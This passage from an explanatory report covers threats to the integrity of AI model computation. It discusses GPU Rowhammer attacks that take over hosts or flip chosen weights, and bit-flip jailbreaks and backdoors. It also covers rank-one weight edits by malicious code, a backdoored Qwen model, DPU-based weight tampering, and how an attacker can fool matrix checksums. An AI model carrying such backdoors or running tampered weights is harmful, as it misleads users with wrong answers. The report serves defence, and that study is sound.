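Detection also comes too late to prevent a takeover. After an uncorrectable error, programs already on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can still use the corrupted data. With the IOMMU off, the researchers needed less than one millisecond of that to gain full control of the host. The undetected triple flip did not halt the programs, so there was no time limit, and the researchers used it to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips without being detected took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The researchers assumed that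 the attacker was the card's only user, which makes the memory layout easier to predict than on a busy shared card.

### Can an attacker choose what the model does?

If bit flips reduce a model's accuracy to 0.1%, anyone who tests it will notice and can restore it by reloading the weights. The attack is much harder to notice if the model works normally except where the attacker wants it to misbehave.

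Lin and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on such attacks. *PrisonBreak*, by Coalson, Woo and colleagues, concerns jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. According to its title, this takes at most 25 targeted bit flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, argues that one flip is enough to plant a backdoor in a neural network, so that it misbehaves when its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. These changes are tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of bits or more in a large language model.

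The attacker has to flip the right bits, however, and generally needs a copy of the weights to find them, which makes openly published models easier targets. The attacker also has to place each chosen bit in a memory cell that will flip in the right direction. About one cell in 540 million on the A6000 can flip at GPUHammer's rate, and about one in 75,000 at GPUThor's.

That difference probably decides whether an attacker can flip a single chosen bit. The memory manager in the *GPUHammer* tests could place data at any multiple of 256 bytes, which gives about 200 million positions on a 48-gigabyte card. At GPUThor's rate, some 2,700 of these would put the chosen bit on a weak cell, and perhaps half of those cells would flip the right way. At GPUHammer's rate, there would most likely be none. If the attacker needs to flip two chosen bits and can only move the model as one block, the expected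 number of positions that suit both is about 0.04 even at GPUThor's rate, so usually no position works. But software normally stores a model in many separate pieces, and an attacker who can place them independently faces the easier single-bit odds for each. How practical a 25-flip attack is therefore depends heavily on how much control the attacker has over the victim's memory.

When ECC is on, changing a weight directly is much harder, because ECC repairs a single flip and a double flip shuts the card down. An attacker who controls the page tables can avoid this difficulty by writing any value to any weight, however many bits that changes.

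### Which cards are at risk

All the flips in these studies occurred on cards with GDDR6 memory. The data-centre GPUs that run the largest models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the in-package memory described earlier. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100, a server GPU with HBM. *GPUThor* found none on an A30, which also has HBM, or on the L4 and L40, which are newer data-centre cards with GDDR6.

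These results are encouraging but don't establish that HBM is immune. The researchers used access patterns they had developed on GDDR6, and *GPUThor* tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of these other cards. Earlier laboratory work cited in *GPUHammer* flipped bits in HBM2 chips after opening a row around 20,000 times. HBM on the A100 and later server GPUs also has error correction inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips.

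Some press coverage said GPUThor might be able to take over an A100. Lin and colleagues did not test that card, but they reason that a triple flip there would also pass as a corrected error because the A100 uses the same strength of ECC. That is very likely true, but nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer flip on an A100. The A100 can also confine a detected error to the program that hit it, which makes it harder to use such errors to shut down other tenants.

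All of these attacks require the attacker's code to run on the GPU that holds the target. Sending prompts to a hosted model is not enough. After GDDRHammer, Sims noted in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer in a real attack. GPUThor's code, due for release on 15 November 2026 according to The Next Web, will make the attack easier to repeat.

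### Defences and what they cost

ECC is still worth having because it forces an attacker to find two or three weak cells close together instead of one. It also counts corrected errors, and a sudden rise can reveal an attack in progress, though the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. On the A6000, ECC takes 6.25% of the memory and slows model inference by up to 10%, according to Lin and colleagues' summary of *GPUHammer*. A stronger code could repair several flips at once, but would take more memory and bandwidth.

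OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for research, passed on NVIDIA's advice to combine ECC with IOMMU isolation rather than rely on ECC alone. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The IOMMU does block the 10-millisecond route, but GPUBreach and the silent triple flip both got past it, so operators can't rely on it alone either. It also doesn't protect weights that are already on the card.

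The more thorough remedies are in the memory hardware. Refresh management gives the memory extra time to refresh threatened rows when activity is high. Per-row activation counting tracks every row separately, so an attacker can't hide repeated activations of one row by activating many decoy rows. Owners can't add per-row counting to a GDDR6 card they already have, and Lin and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how much such defences would slow GPUs or how much storage they would need. Cryptographic tags on memory, like those in the previous section, would also expose flips.

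Software can check the weights themselves. The operator computes a checksum, a short value derived from all the weights, when the model is loaded, then recomputes it from time to time and reloads the model if the two differ. Reading every weight once takes about as much memory traffic as one decode step, so a check after every 1,000 steps would add roughly 0.1%, plus the time for the calculation. The model could still give wrong answers between checks. The check also misses changes to page tables, library code or the KV cache, and an attacker who has taken over the host can disable it. (Checksums on matrix products, which engineers use against faulty hardware, test the calculation instead of the stored weights.)

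The simplest way for a model's owner to protect it from other tenants is not to share a GPU with them. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode gives a whole GPU to one customer, and its partitioning feature assigns customers separate memory channels. According to *GPUHammer*, both keep an attacker's rows out of the banks that hold the victim's data. The drawback is idle capacity when a customer can't fill a whole GPU, or less flexibility in dividing it up. Exclusive use doesn't protect the host, however, because the attack on the ECC-protected A6000 needed no second tenant. A provider that rents out whole GPUs still has to guard its own machine against the customer's code, and a customer who runs someone else's code on a private GPU still has to guard the model against that code.

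## What else makes a model compute the wrong thing?

A model can give wrong answers even when nobody has disturbed its memory. Each request also depends on a loader, mathematical libraries, a compiler, a driver, a router and several small computers that manage the server. An attacker who controls any of these can change the result, as can an ordinary bug or a worn chip.

The usual first defence is a signature on the weight file. The publisher hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a download is the file the publisher released. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend this check to companies that run openly published models, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They reason that testing shows how a model behaves but not which model it is. The security company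 ProjectDiscovery showed the danger by hiding a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the trigger appeared in its input, the altered model leaked a project's login credentials.

A signature exposes an altered copy like this one, provided the developer signed the original. Like a commitment, though, it doesn't show which weights the GPU later uses.

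### The gap between checking and using

In an ordinary set-up, the central processor (CPU) reads the weight file, hashes it and compares the hash with the signed one. Software then copies the weights to the GPU. If an attacker changes the file or the copy in main memory between these steps, the GPU receives weights the CPU never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

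The gap between checking a model's weights and using them can be long. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) write in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes. A loader can narrow the gap by reading the file once into private memory and hashing that copy. But the weights still have to be copied to the GPU, and they may then stay there for weeks. If the operator checks them only at loading, an attacker has all that time to change them.

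Spoczynski and Melara propose to hash the weights on the GPU itself. Once the weights are in GPU memory, thousands of small processing units hash separate blocks in parallel and combine the results into a tree of hashes. The tree lets software recheck only the blocks that an update has changed. They promise a latency below one millisecond per gigabyte. Reading a gigabyte at one terabyte per second already takes a millisecond, so the GPU would need faster memory than that. Even at a tenth of the promised speed, checking 100 gigabytes would take about a second, which is fast enough for the periodic rechecks that also help against Rowhammer.

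Even after the check is moved, an attacker who has taken over the driver or the hashing program can report the expected hash regardless of what is in memory. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as benefits of future Intel hardware, which would extend a protected virtual machine's boundary to include the GPU. On the hardware they had, their method made the check faster but did not protect it from an attacker who controls the machine.

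### Code between the weights and the answer

Many models come as pickle files, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so loading a malicious file can run an attacker's code. In *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) count pickle loading and the frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow among the known weak points of common AI software.

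Code that runs inside the serving program can rewrite the weights directly. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, did this in a laboratory test with a malicious Python module that edited a model already in GPU memory. They used rank-one model editing, which changes what a model associates with a particular subject. Suppose a matrix $W$ in one layer receives a list of numbers $k$ that represents the subject, and the attacker wants the output to be $v$ instead of $Wk$. In its simplest form, the edit is

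$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{T}}{k^{T}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For any input $x$ at right angles to $k$, the product $k^T x$ is zero, so the output doesn't change. The model therefore answers wrongly on the chosen subject and almost normally elsewhere, which makes the edit much harder to spot than one that stops the model from working. Stojaczyk and Tinoco say that security tools built to monitor the CPU miss it. Their company, Stealthium, sells a tool that monitors the GPU, so they have a commercial interest in this claim. A fresh hash of the weights in GPU memory would also expose the edit.

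Hashing the weights doesn't help if the attacker changes the code that uses them, as in the GPUBreach attack. A GPU carries out each operation by running a small program called a kernel, often from one of NVIDIA's libraries. The GPUBreach team edited a single instruction in such a library, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from up to 80% to roughly zero with a negligible effect on response time, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. A malicious compiler could make the same kind of change while translating a model's code into kernels, and reviewers would find nothing wrong in the source code.

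A hash also doesn't help against an attack on the router, the software that decides which model receives a request. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite work in which attackers manipulated routing without modifying any model or code. If the attack sends a request to a smaller model, every hash still matches because that model's weights are genuine too. Ordinary attestation misses the swap because it only describes what the machine loaded at the start. Researchers are working on monitors that record what the machine does with each request at run time.

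Attackers can exploit flaws in the software surrounding a model. Operators often package AI programs in containers, which share one operating system but are meant to keep each program from accessing the others' files and memory. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, warns that vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's container toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, can let a program escape from its container. On a machine without further isolation, the escaped program may reach the driver and other customers' models.

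A flaw in NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a tool that reports GPU errors, could let an attacker hide the warning signs of tampering or failing hardware, though crashing the tool doesn't change a model's answers. Anyone who can reach the tool's debugging pages can flood them with requests until it runs out of memory and crashes. NVIDIA rated the flaw (CVE-2026-47483) 8.2 out of 10 for severity, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). Researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the tool to the internet, about a quarter of them with the debugging pages open.

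### The other computers in the server

An AI server contains computers that its users never see. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators control the machine remotely. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network device whose own processors take over networking and security work from the main processor. Each runs its own firmware. A DPU can also read and write the server's main memory without going through the main processor (direct memory access).

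These devices have a poor security record. NVIDIA researchers found that one BMC's login code compared usernames character by character and stopped at the first mismatch, so the response time revealed how many characters an attacker had guessed correctly. The BMC's firmware also kept encrypted passwords next to their decryption keys, in a database that outsiders could query. Eclypsium's 2019 *Cloudborne* research showed that malicious code in a BMC can survive both an operating system reinstall and the machine's transfer to another customer. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael describe bypassing secure boot, the check that a device starts only approved firmware, on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and then attacking the host's memory from it.

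In October 2026 Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack on an AI model. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, presents the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to a DPU or a BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Eclypsium said that the attack takes less than a minute and that the model's user notices nothing.

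In one of the researchers' tests, changing weights this way made a model assign a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The weight file on disk could have had a valid signature throughout.

NVIDIA replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. It presumably meant the IOMMU or something similar. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts CNN consulted, likewise said that the attack was fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, though he saw no reason to doubt the findings. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them.

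The two companies largely agree about the mechanism. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, makes the broader claim that compromising any one component could let an attacker change a model's weights. The attack that CNN describes supports a narrower claim, about machines with weak settings and a reachable DPU or BMC. How serious that is depends mostly on how many data centres run such machines, and nobody quoted in CNN's report gave an estimate.

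### Chips that calculate wrongly

Wrong results also occur without an attacker. In silent data corruption, faulty hardware produces a wrong result and raises no error. The cause is often a defect that shows up only at certain temperatures or loads, or after long use. Error-correcting code in memory doesn't catch a wrong multiplication, because the result is already wrong when it reaches memory.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites rates published by Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure works out to one interruption every nine days across about 16,000 GPUs, or one for roughly every 400 years of a single GPU's work. A large fleet therefore encounters the problem routinely, even though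 it is rare on any one chip. Both figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

Ma and colleagues studied the effects of such faults on 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they miscalculated. They trained identical models on each faulty server and a healthy one at the same time. A compiler fixed the order of all operations, so healthy servers produced bit-for-bit identical results and any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

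The faults varied widely. In one setting, three of the servers made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of the numbers wrong in the output of the attention step. Errors tended to come in bursts, and some wrong values were trillions of times larger or smaller than the correct ones. But in a separate test, the combined error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

Over 2,500 steps of training from scratch, the loss looked the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the weights drifted apart. On one server the weights matched exactly until step 450 and then quickly diverged. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most servers, however often those servers made errors. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only makes a small initial difference, which the training process itself then widens.

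A fault that changes the course of training doesn't always make the model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of questions, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's about as much as if the training data had been shuffled differently. But one faulty server produced models that scored zero on two of the six sets. The healthy server's model scored 90.79% on one of those two, where the faulty server's loss had spiked too near the end of training for the model to recover.

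These experiments ran the whole model on a single bad server, which made the effects more visible than they would be in a large run with one bad server among thousands. But the models were small by current standards and the runs were short, so rarer kinds of damage may not have appeared.

Two later studies looked for protection that needs less computation. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) watch for suspicious weight updates and repeat the latest training step when they find one. This worked on models of up to 1.3 billion weights. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that faults in computing attention's queries and keys did lasting damage, so they repeat those calculations and use lighter measures elsewhere, which adds 1.65–6.76% to the running time. They tested this with artificially injected faults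 on models of about a billion weights or fewer. Ma and colleagues caution that simulated faults may differ from those in production.

Ma and colleagues suggest repeating a sample of the work. A large run splits each batch among several copies of the model, so one extra copy could check the others in turn, redoing one copy's work at each step and comparing gradients. In a run with 100 copies, this would add about 1% to the computation and check each copy once every 100 steps.

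### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Engineers can also check a multiplication without repeating it. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published the classic method in 1984. Before multiplying two matrices, the computer adds a row of column sums to the first and a column of row sums to the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \\ \mathbf{4} & \mathbf{6} \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 & \mathbf{11} \\ 7 & 8 & \mathbf{15} \end{pmatrix}
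=
\begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 & \mathbf{41} \\ 43 & 50 & \mathbf{93} \\ \mathbf{62} & \mathbf{72} & \mathbf{134} \end{pmatrix}$$

The ordinary product is the two-by-two block at the top left of the result. The bold numbers around it should equal its row and column sums, because adding up rows before a multiplication gives the same result as adding them up afterwards. Suppose a fault turns the 50 into 58. The second row now adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The error is where that row and column meet, and subtracting the difference of 8 corrects it.

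For two $n \times n$ matrices, the extra row and column increase the number of multiplications by a fraction of about $2/n$, or 0.05% when $n$ is 4,096. Computing and comparing the sums also takes some time.

Real models use rounded numbers, so the sums never match exactly and the check has to tolerate small differences. Ma and colleagues used the rule

$$\lVert Cw - A(Bw) \rVert_\infty > k\,u\,\lVert A \rVert_\infty \lVert B \rVert_\infty$$

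where $A$ and $B$ are the matrices, $C$ is the computed product, $w$ is a column of ones, $k$ is the length of each sum of products and $u$ is the relative rounding error of the number format. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest row total, ignoring signs. The check reports an error when the left side is larger.

With 32-bit numbers, the check raised frequent alarms on only one of the faulty servers and few or none on the others. In bfloat16, which has a short mantissa, the mathematical basis for the threshold no longer holds, and the check raised false alarms on healthy servers. To explain the missing alarms, Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors may have been too small to exceed the tolerance or may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The check also made the chips work less intensively, which may have led to fewer errors. So the experiment doesn't show how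 many errors there were to find, but it is evidence against relying on checksums alone.

Checksums are also designed for accidental errors. A random fault is unlikely to alter an entry and all the related sums by matching amounts, but an attacker who can write to the result can change 50 to 58 and then add 8 to the row sum of 93, the column sum of 72 and the total of 134, so that everything still adds up. The attacker can also leave the sums alone and add 8 to the 19 and the 50 while subtracting 8 from the 22 and the 43, which keeps every row and column total the same. If the attacker changes the weights before the computer calculates the sums, the check passes because the computer correctly multiplied the wrong matrix. Resisting an attacker requires, among other things, a test with random numbers that the attacker can't predict.

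### Wrong answers from software bugs

Software can also have bugs that no check on weights or multiplications would catch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that worsened some of its Claude models' replies in August and September 2025.

The first bug was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic balanced load then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same servers, so some users got many bad replies while others saw nothing unusual. The second bug was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word.

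The third bug took longer to explain. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token before choosing the next one, and they added a workaround. The cause was that the compiler ran some steps in 32-bit precision and others in bfloat16, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.4010, which rounds to about 0.4004 in bfloat16. If one step sets the cut-off at 0.4010 and another compares the rounded value with it, the software drops the token because the rounded value is below the cut-off.

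In late August 2025 the engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. The software used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly. If the search missed any tokens, they were supposed to be improbable ones. When compiled for TPUs, however, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared could also depend on which operations ran before or after the search, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact search, which was slightly less efficient.

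In all three cases, the model's weights could have passed any signature check. Attestation would probably not have helped either, because the servers were running the software Anthropic had chosen to deploy. Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality to cope with demand, but its users could not confirm that from the replies.

Anthropic's privacy controls made the diagnosis harder. They limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad replies. Faults would be even harder to diagnose in a service that hides every prompt from its operator, and the operator would need other ways to detect them.

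### Why small errors go unnoticed

Neural networks tolerate small numerical errors. Each output combines thousands of products, so one slightly wrong product usually changes the total little. Providers rely on this tolerance when they quantise weights, but it also means a faulty calculation often produces a plausible reply.

An error in a language model's computation may be hard to see in its output. In the final step, the software turns each token's score $z_i$ into a probability proportional to $e^{z_i}$. If an error raises one score by 0.01, the odds of choosing that token rise by about 1%, so a probability of 40% would become about 40.24%. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would have to run the same prompt about 170,000 times to distinguish the two probabilities with reasonable confidence.

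Ordinary quality tests can miss these errors. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which can hide a real loss of one point. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and said that its tests missed the problems users were reporting because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Training loss can also miss errors. One server that Ma and colleagues tested miscalculated throughout, yet its loss curve matched the healthy server's.

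Comparing the numbers themselves is far more sensitive. The cloud provider that supplied the faulty servers has each machine do a short training run and compares the output with stored results. Any difference reveals a fault. This test works only if the software performs every operation in the same order each time, and only while no customer is using the machine. A server that passes and then joins a training run for several months can start to fail long before its next test.

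## How does hardware isolation protect a running model?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. A company can use one to run a model on a rented server without letting the server's operator read the prompts or the weights. For a large model, the isolated area has to cover both the CPU, which runs the program that handles requests, and the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic.

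### Shutting out the hypervisor

The CPU provides a confidential virtual machine, which runs entirely inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to each virtual machine, but it can no longer read the data inside.

The processor keeps track of which memory belongs to which virtual machine and stops the hypervisor from changing it. It also encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key, as Gu and colleagues explain, so a hypervisor or another virtual machine that tries to read the memory gets nothing intelligible. (Against someone with physical access the protection is weaker, since the encryption lacks freshness.)

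Disks and network cards can't reach this private memory either. To use them, software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory, where the device can fetch it. That is enough for a disk, which only has to store the encrypted data, but a GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs the key and its own protection.

A confidential virtual machine isolates a large amount of software, including an operating system, drivers and the model-serving software, but the hardware does not protect these components from one another. Intel's older SGX isolates only part of a program, which leaves less code to trust but requires developers to split their programs in two.

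### Extending the boundary to the GPU

NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a protected mode. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed how this mode works on an H100 attached to an AMD server.

Protection begins with secure boot. The GPU contains several small processors that manage it. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, running code fixed in the chip, and checks NVIDIA's signature on its own firmware. NVIDIA's driver then supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which handles general management of the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor checks the first piece of this firmware, which in turn checks the rest. A third processor, called SEC2, starts later and verifies and decrypts incoming commands. An attacker can write altered firmware to the GPU, but the GPU won't run it without a valid signature. An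 old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, which is one reason the user also needs attestation.

Next, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU System Processor use the industry protocol SPDM to agree on a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from that secret. Most of these belong to the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU and use different keys for each direction. Each channel also counts its messages, so an attacker on the bus can't replay an old one.

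Normally a server's administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings, and can read its memory. In protected mode, a firewall blocks the host's access to most of the registers and to all of a protected memory region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with protection off to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do, so an outsider can't tell whether the exposed ones are harmless.

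The firewall also limits what data can leave protected memory. Once a compute engine has accessed that memory, it can't access anything outside it, so even a malicious kernel can't write a user's prompt directly to shared memory. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first.

A prompt therefore reaches the GPU in several steps:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the prompt with a session key and writes it to a staging buffer.
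2. A copy engine fetches it over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU.
3. The copy engine checks the authentication tag and decrypts the prompt into protected memory.
4. The GPU computes on the plaintext, and a copy engine encrypts the result before sending it back.

Part of this path runs through NVIDIA's closed CUDA software, so Gu and colleagues had to infer some of it. They also found that some bookkeeping data crosses the bus unencrypted. Tests on the newer B200 GPU provide independent evidence that bulk data is encrypted. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) moved 8.25 gigabytes from the GPU to the CPU, and the decryption routine handled 8.44 gigabytes in 17,505 calls.

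When a customer gives up the GPU, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the next customer gets access.

### From a key in the chip to a released secret

A remote user can't see whether hardware isolation is switched on, so an operator could run an ordinary server and claim that it is protected. Attestation gives the user evidence through two signed reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU.

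Chantasantitam and colleagues describe Intel's procedure for producing the CPU report. When the hypervisor creates a confidential virtual machine, Intel software called the TDX module, which manages such machines, hashes the machine's starting contents. The processor later combines this hash with a hash of the TDX module, a log of further measurements and a short field that software in the virtual machine can fill with any data. It authenticates the resulting report with a key that stays on the chip. Outsiders can't check the report without that key, so a separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, verifies the report and signs it with another key that they can trace back to Intel.

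The virtual machine can fill the report's free field with a hash of its own public key and a random number the user has just sent. The random number shows that the report is new, and the public key lets the user encrypt a prompt so that only this virtual machine can read it. If the report were not tied to that key, an operator could forward a genuine report from one protected machine and collect the prompts on another.

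NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key.

The verifier (the software that checks the report) collects a chain of five certificates to show that the attestation key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. The chain runs from NVIDIA's root certificate through certificates for the GPU model, the factory's provisioning authority and the individual chip to one for the attestation key. The driver supplies three of the five, including the root. A tampered driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy instead. It also checks an NVIDIA online service to see whether any certificate has been withdrawn.

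The verifier requests the report itself only after this step. The report contains 64 measurement records, each holding a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. The check fails if any measurement doesn't match. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

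The model's owner can release the key to the encrypted weights once the evidence from both the CPU and the GPU has passed verification, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A user's software can make the same check before it sends a prompt.

Every step of this procedure depends on someone:

| What the user wants to know | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|
| Which virtual machine started | Intel or AMD, for the processor, its firmware and the signing keys |
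| Whether the GPU is genuine | NVIDIA, for the key in the chip and the certificates |
| Which firmware the GPU runs | NVIDIA, for the circuits and code that take the measurements |
| Whether that firmware is acceptable | NVIDIA, for the reference values and the list of withdrawn certificates |
| Whether the comparison was honest | whoever wrote or runs the verifier |
| Whether the software inside is safe | whoever built and reviewed the virtual machine |

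The software that verifies the GPU often runs inside the confidential virtual machine. Its result is then only as reliable as that machine, so a remote user must first check the CPU's report to confirm that the verifier is unaltered. NVIDIA also runs a remote verification service, which avoids this dependence but makes NVIDIA the verifier in addition to its other roles.

Attestation therefore moves much of the user's trust from the operator to the chip makers. For most customers that is probably an improvement, because a chip maker has less reason than a cloud provider to care about one customer's prompts and usually has no access to the building. It helps less for someone who distrusts the chip makers, such as a foreign government. The last row of the table is also easy to overlook. A hash identifies the software exactly but does not show how good it is, so someone has to read the code,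 build it and confirm that the hashes match.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) states that the H100's protected mode relies solely on access control, such as the firewall, and does not encrypt the GPU's memory at run time. Some descriptions of these products claim that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, which is wrong for the H100.

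The next generation, Blackwell, includes the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package. According to NVIDIA's release notes, traffic between the GPU and this memory is encrypted, which makes sense because someone could attach an interposer between the two.

The B200 and B300, which are meant for the largest models, have in-package memory like the H100's. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stays encrypted in GPU memory on this kind of system. But their list of what the B200 encrypts covers copies over PCIe, commands to the GPU and traffic between GPUs, and omits the GPU's own memory. They didn't test the memory's protection. Like the H100, the B200 probably leaves its memory unencrypted, though this is an inference from the list and the similar packaging.

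NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could mean either encryption or access control.

| GPU | Where its memory is | Encrypted in use? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | in the package | no |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | separate chips | yes |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | in the package | probably not |
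| Rubin | in the package | not clear from NVIDIA's description |

A hostile administrator attacks through software, and the firewall blocks these attacks on all of these GPUs. Encryption would mainly add protection against someone who opens the package with laboratory equipment, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

### Models that need several GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so they are split across several. In an eight-GPU server, the GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Anyone who can tap those links or the switches between them could read or alter those results.

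NVIDIA's first software for the H100 allowed only one protected GPU per virtual machine, which avoided the problem of protecting traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA later released a mode called Protected PCIe for eight-GPU Hopper servers. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, according to Gu and colleagues, leaves NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, unencrypted for speed. Users therefore have to trust that nobody has tampered with the connections inside the server.

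Blackwell adds encryption to NVLink for up to eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured 11–18% less bandwidth between B200s with encryption on, and small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Protection also disables a feature that lets the switches send one message to several GPUs at once, so some software must use a slower method.

NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system will extend protection to a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single security domain. That would suit models that don't fit in one server, but the user would have to trust many more chips and links within that domain.

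A related change, trusted I/O, would remove the staging buffers. The CPU would accept an attested GPU into the virtual machine's boundary, and the GPU could then read the machine's private memory directly while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Software would no longer have to encrypt each transfer, and programmers would have fewer chances to leave something unprotected by mistake. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have designs for this, and Linux gained initial support in February 2026. But Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and Asad and Grunseid found that the later driver they tested still used them too.

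### What the protection costs

Hardware isolation barely slows the arithmetic, because the GPU computes on plaintext. The slowdown comes from communication, and its size varies a great deal with the software.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they probably have an interest in reporting low figures. But their method is careful. They ran the same software on the same machine with protection on and off, and they published the bad results as well as the good ones.

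One cost arises whenever the CPU gives the GPU a kernel to run. The command has to cross an encrypted channel, which raised the time per kernel from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A decode step can involve some 185 of these commands, so protection should add about

$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

to every step. In a test with a nine-billion-weight model and eight requests at a time, a step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, which is close to the prediction. That was a loss of a third of the throughput (the number of tokens per second). With more requests in each batch the same delay is spread over more tokens.

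Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the whole step in advance as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays after a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 kernels, protection made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph and 4% longer with one.

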